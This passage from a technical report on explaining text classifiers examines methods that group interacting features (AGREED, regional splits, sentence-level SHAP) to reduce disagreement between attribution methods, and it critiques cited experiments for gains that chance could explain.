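On synthetic tables with known groups, AGREED and two existing grouping methods all recovered those groups. On a real marketing dataset, disagreement between methods generally fell as the groups grew, including for pairs of methods that the search had not compared. Infidelity and two other error measures also moved towards zero. The gain was larger for a model built mostly from pairwise interactions than for boosted decision trees, which can combine many features at once.

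For images, AGREED forms new groups for every picture and merges only neighbouring patches. Laberge and Ahmad tested it on MiniImageNet pictures with VGG16, ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt. It produced less disagreement and lower infidelity than a fixed grid or a standard method of cutting images into segments. The average patch size was the same in each case, so its advantage did not come simply from larger patches.

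Herbinger and colleagues instead reduce interactions by dividing the possible inputs into regions and explaining the model separately in each. They trained models to predict hourly bike rentals, where the hour has a different effect on working days than on days off. For a boosted-tree model, splitting the data once reduced the disagreement between a method that counts interactions fully and one that ignores them to 30% of its original size, and three levels of splits reduced it to 4%.

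In the film example, one region could be all texts that contain "not". Within it, "good" always contributes −0.40, and the methods agree. But "not" is present in every text of the region, so it gets a score of zero and would disappear from the rationale.

### Obstacles on text

Laberge and Ahmad report tests on tables and images only, and nobody appears to have tested AGREED on a text classifier. The theorem applies to text, since it concerns functions of features and tokens are features, but the search is less certain to work on text.

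If a few merges are enough, the main difficulty is that about half of the runs in step 2 give the classifier a single word, which is even further from its training data than the short rationales used to measure sufficiency. If the classifier gives odd outputs for such inputs, AGREED will count them as interaction and merge words that have little to do with each other. The number of runs is a smaller problem. For 200 tokens, step 2 needs 402 forward runs to cover each word alone, each word removed, the full text and the empty text. Step 3 needs at least one more run for each of the 199 possible partners, and every later merge adds further runs. LIME uses 5,000 runs by default.

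Merging only neighbours would produce contiguous spans, which people find easier to read. But in "not a film I would call good", the algorithm could then join "not" and "good" only by including every word between them. Without this restriction, it could group the two words directly, but it would have many more pairs to check.

Language models may also have too many interactions for small groups to capture. A transformer computes each word's representation from the words around it, so it may behave more like the boosted trees than like the model with mostly pairwise interactions. Fixed groups are not an easy substitute, since the syntactic spans of Kamp and colleagues raised agreement hardly more than would be expected by chance.

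Xu, Cueppers and Vreeken (2024) also divide features into interacting parts, and balance how well the parts represent the model against how complex the explanation is. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes networks that learn their own groups and make predictions from them. This changes the classifier, so the method can't explain one already in use.

### News articles in segments

The closest experiment on text is in *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024), revised in November 2025 as *Let's Agree to Disagree*. Aswani and Shetty explained summaries instead of class predictions. They used LIME, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and attention, of which only LIME is among the four scorers compared in this report. They took 500 articles from each of two news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and combined the token scores into sentence scores.

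They then grouped each article's sentences by meaning, using a clustering algorithm, and had the model summarise every segment separately. The scorers explained these new summaries, and Aswani and Shetty averaged the agreement over the segments. Some of their results were:

| Dataset and scorers | Measure | Whole article | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, attention and Gradient SHAP | Shared sentences in the top 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
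| CNN/DailyMail, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP | Shared sentences in the top 4 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| XSum, attention and LIME | Top-4 sentences in the same place | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| XSum, attention and DeepLIFT | Sentence pairs in the same order | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| XSum, attention and DeepLIFT | Spearman rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Aswani and Shetty conclude that segmentation significantly reduces disagreement, though they call their hypothesis only partially supported because the rank correlations did not improve.

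Chance could explain much of the improvement in the first three rows. Two random selections of 4 sentences from a 30-sentence article overlap by 13% on average. In a six-sentence segment, they overlap by 67%, as high as the results for CNN/DailyMail. The chance of finding the same sentence in a given position also rises, from 1 in 30 to 1 in 6. The last two measures don't favor short lists in this way, and both fell. Dividing the articles into random segments of the same sizes would show how much grouping by meaning contributed, but Aswani and Shetty report no such control.

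The experiment also doesn't test the theory about interactions. Aswani and Shetty based it on the regional explanations of Laberge and colleagues, where a region is a set of possible inputs, such as all working days, rather than part of one input. Summarising each segment separately prevents sentences in different segments from interacting, but it replaces the original summary with several new ones, so even perfect agreement would not explain the original.

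### Whole sentences as units

Scoring larger units of text is an older idea. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared token scores with sentence scores from SHAP and integrated gradients. Both methods' scores add up to the change in output, so the token scores within a sentence can be summed to score the sentence. SHAP can also score sentences directly by dropping them whole. A review of 12 sentences has only 4,096 combinations of present and absent sentences, few enough to try them all, while 200 tokens have far too many.

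Two classifiers differed only in their random starting values. The top quarter of the features in their explanations of each text overlapped more when the features were sentences. Repeated runs of SHAP on the same classifier also varied less with sentences as features.

Another test compared a trained classifier with one whose upper layers had random weights. A good explanation method should give different results for the two. With BERT on film reviews, the top sentences had no overlap in almost half the cases. Zafar and colleagues count this in favour of scoring sentences, but short lists often have no overlap by chance. Two random choices of 3 sentences out of 12 share no sentences 38% of the time.

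These tests measure how stable one scorer is, not whether different scorers agree or are faithful. Two classifiers with the same predictions may rely on different words in the same sentence, and sentence scores would hide that difference.

Zafar and colleagues asked people to label texts with about 10% of each text highlighted, either as separate words or as whole sentences. People were more accurate with highlighted sentences and took a similar amount of time or less. Highlighting sentences is therefore useful for someone checking labels, but this result is not evidence of faithfulness.

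### What a larger group hides

It is easy to make the scorers agree if the groups can be any size. If the whole text is one group, occlusion, LIME and integrated gradients all give it the same score, F(x) minus F at the baseline, but the rationale is then the entire text.

Smaller groups lose less detail, but they still lose some. If "the plot drags but the acting is superb" becomes one group, its score is the balance of praise and criticism, and a reader can't see that "drags" counted against the prediction. Groups also use up more of the words allowed in a rationale. In the toy review, deleting the redundant pair and the three-word phrase removes five words and lowers the score by 2.0. Deleting three well-chosen words can lower it by the same amount. In the slides for their conference talk, Laberge and Ahmad leave open how to interpret a group's contribution.

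Grouping "not good" loses little, since neither word affects this classifier's output much without the other. It is therefore reasonable to group only the words that interact most strongly and accept some disagreement between scorers about the rest.

Another option is to score the words separately and list their interaction as its own entry, for example +0.60 for "good", −0.10 for "not" and −1.00 for their interaction. Herbinger and colleagues allow for this by leaving pairwise interactions in the explanation and removing only the more complex ones. For language models, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues) searches for the few interactions that matter in inputs of about 1,000 features, whereas earlier methods handled only around 20. The resulting explanation is a list of words and word combinations, which is harder to show as highlighted text.
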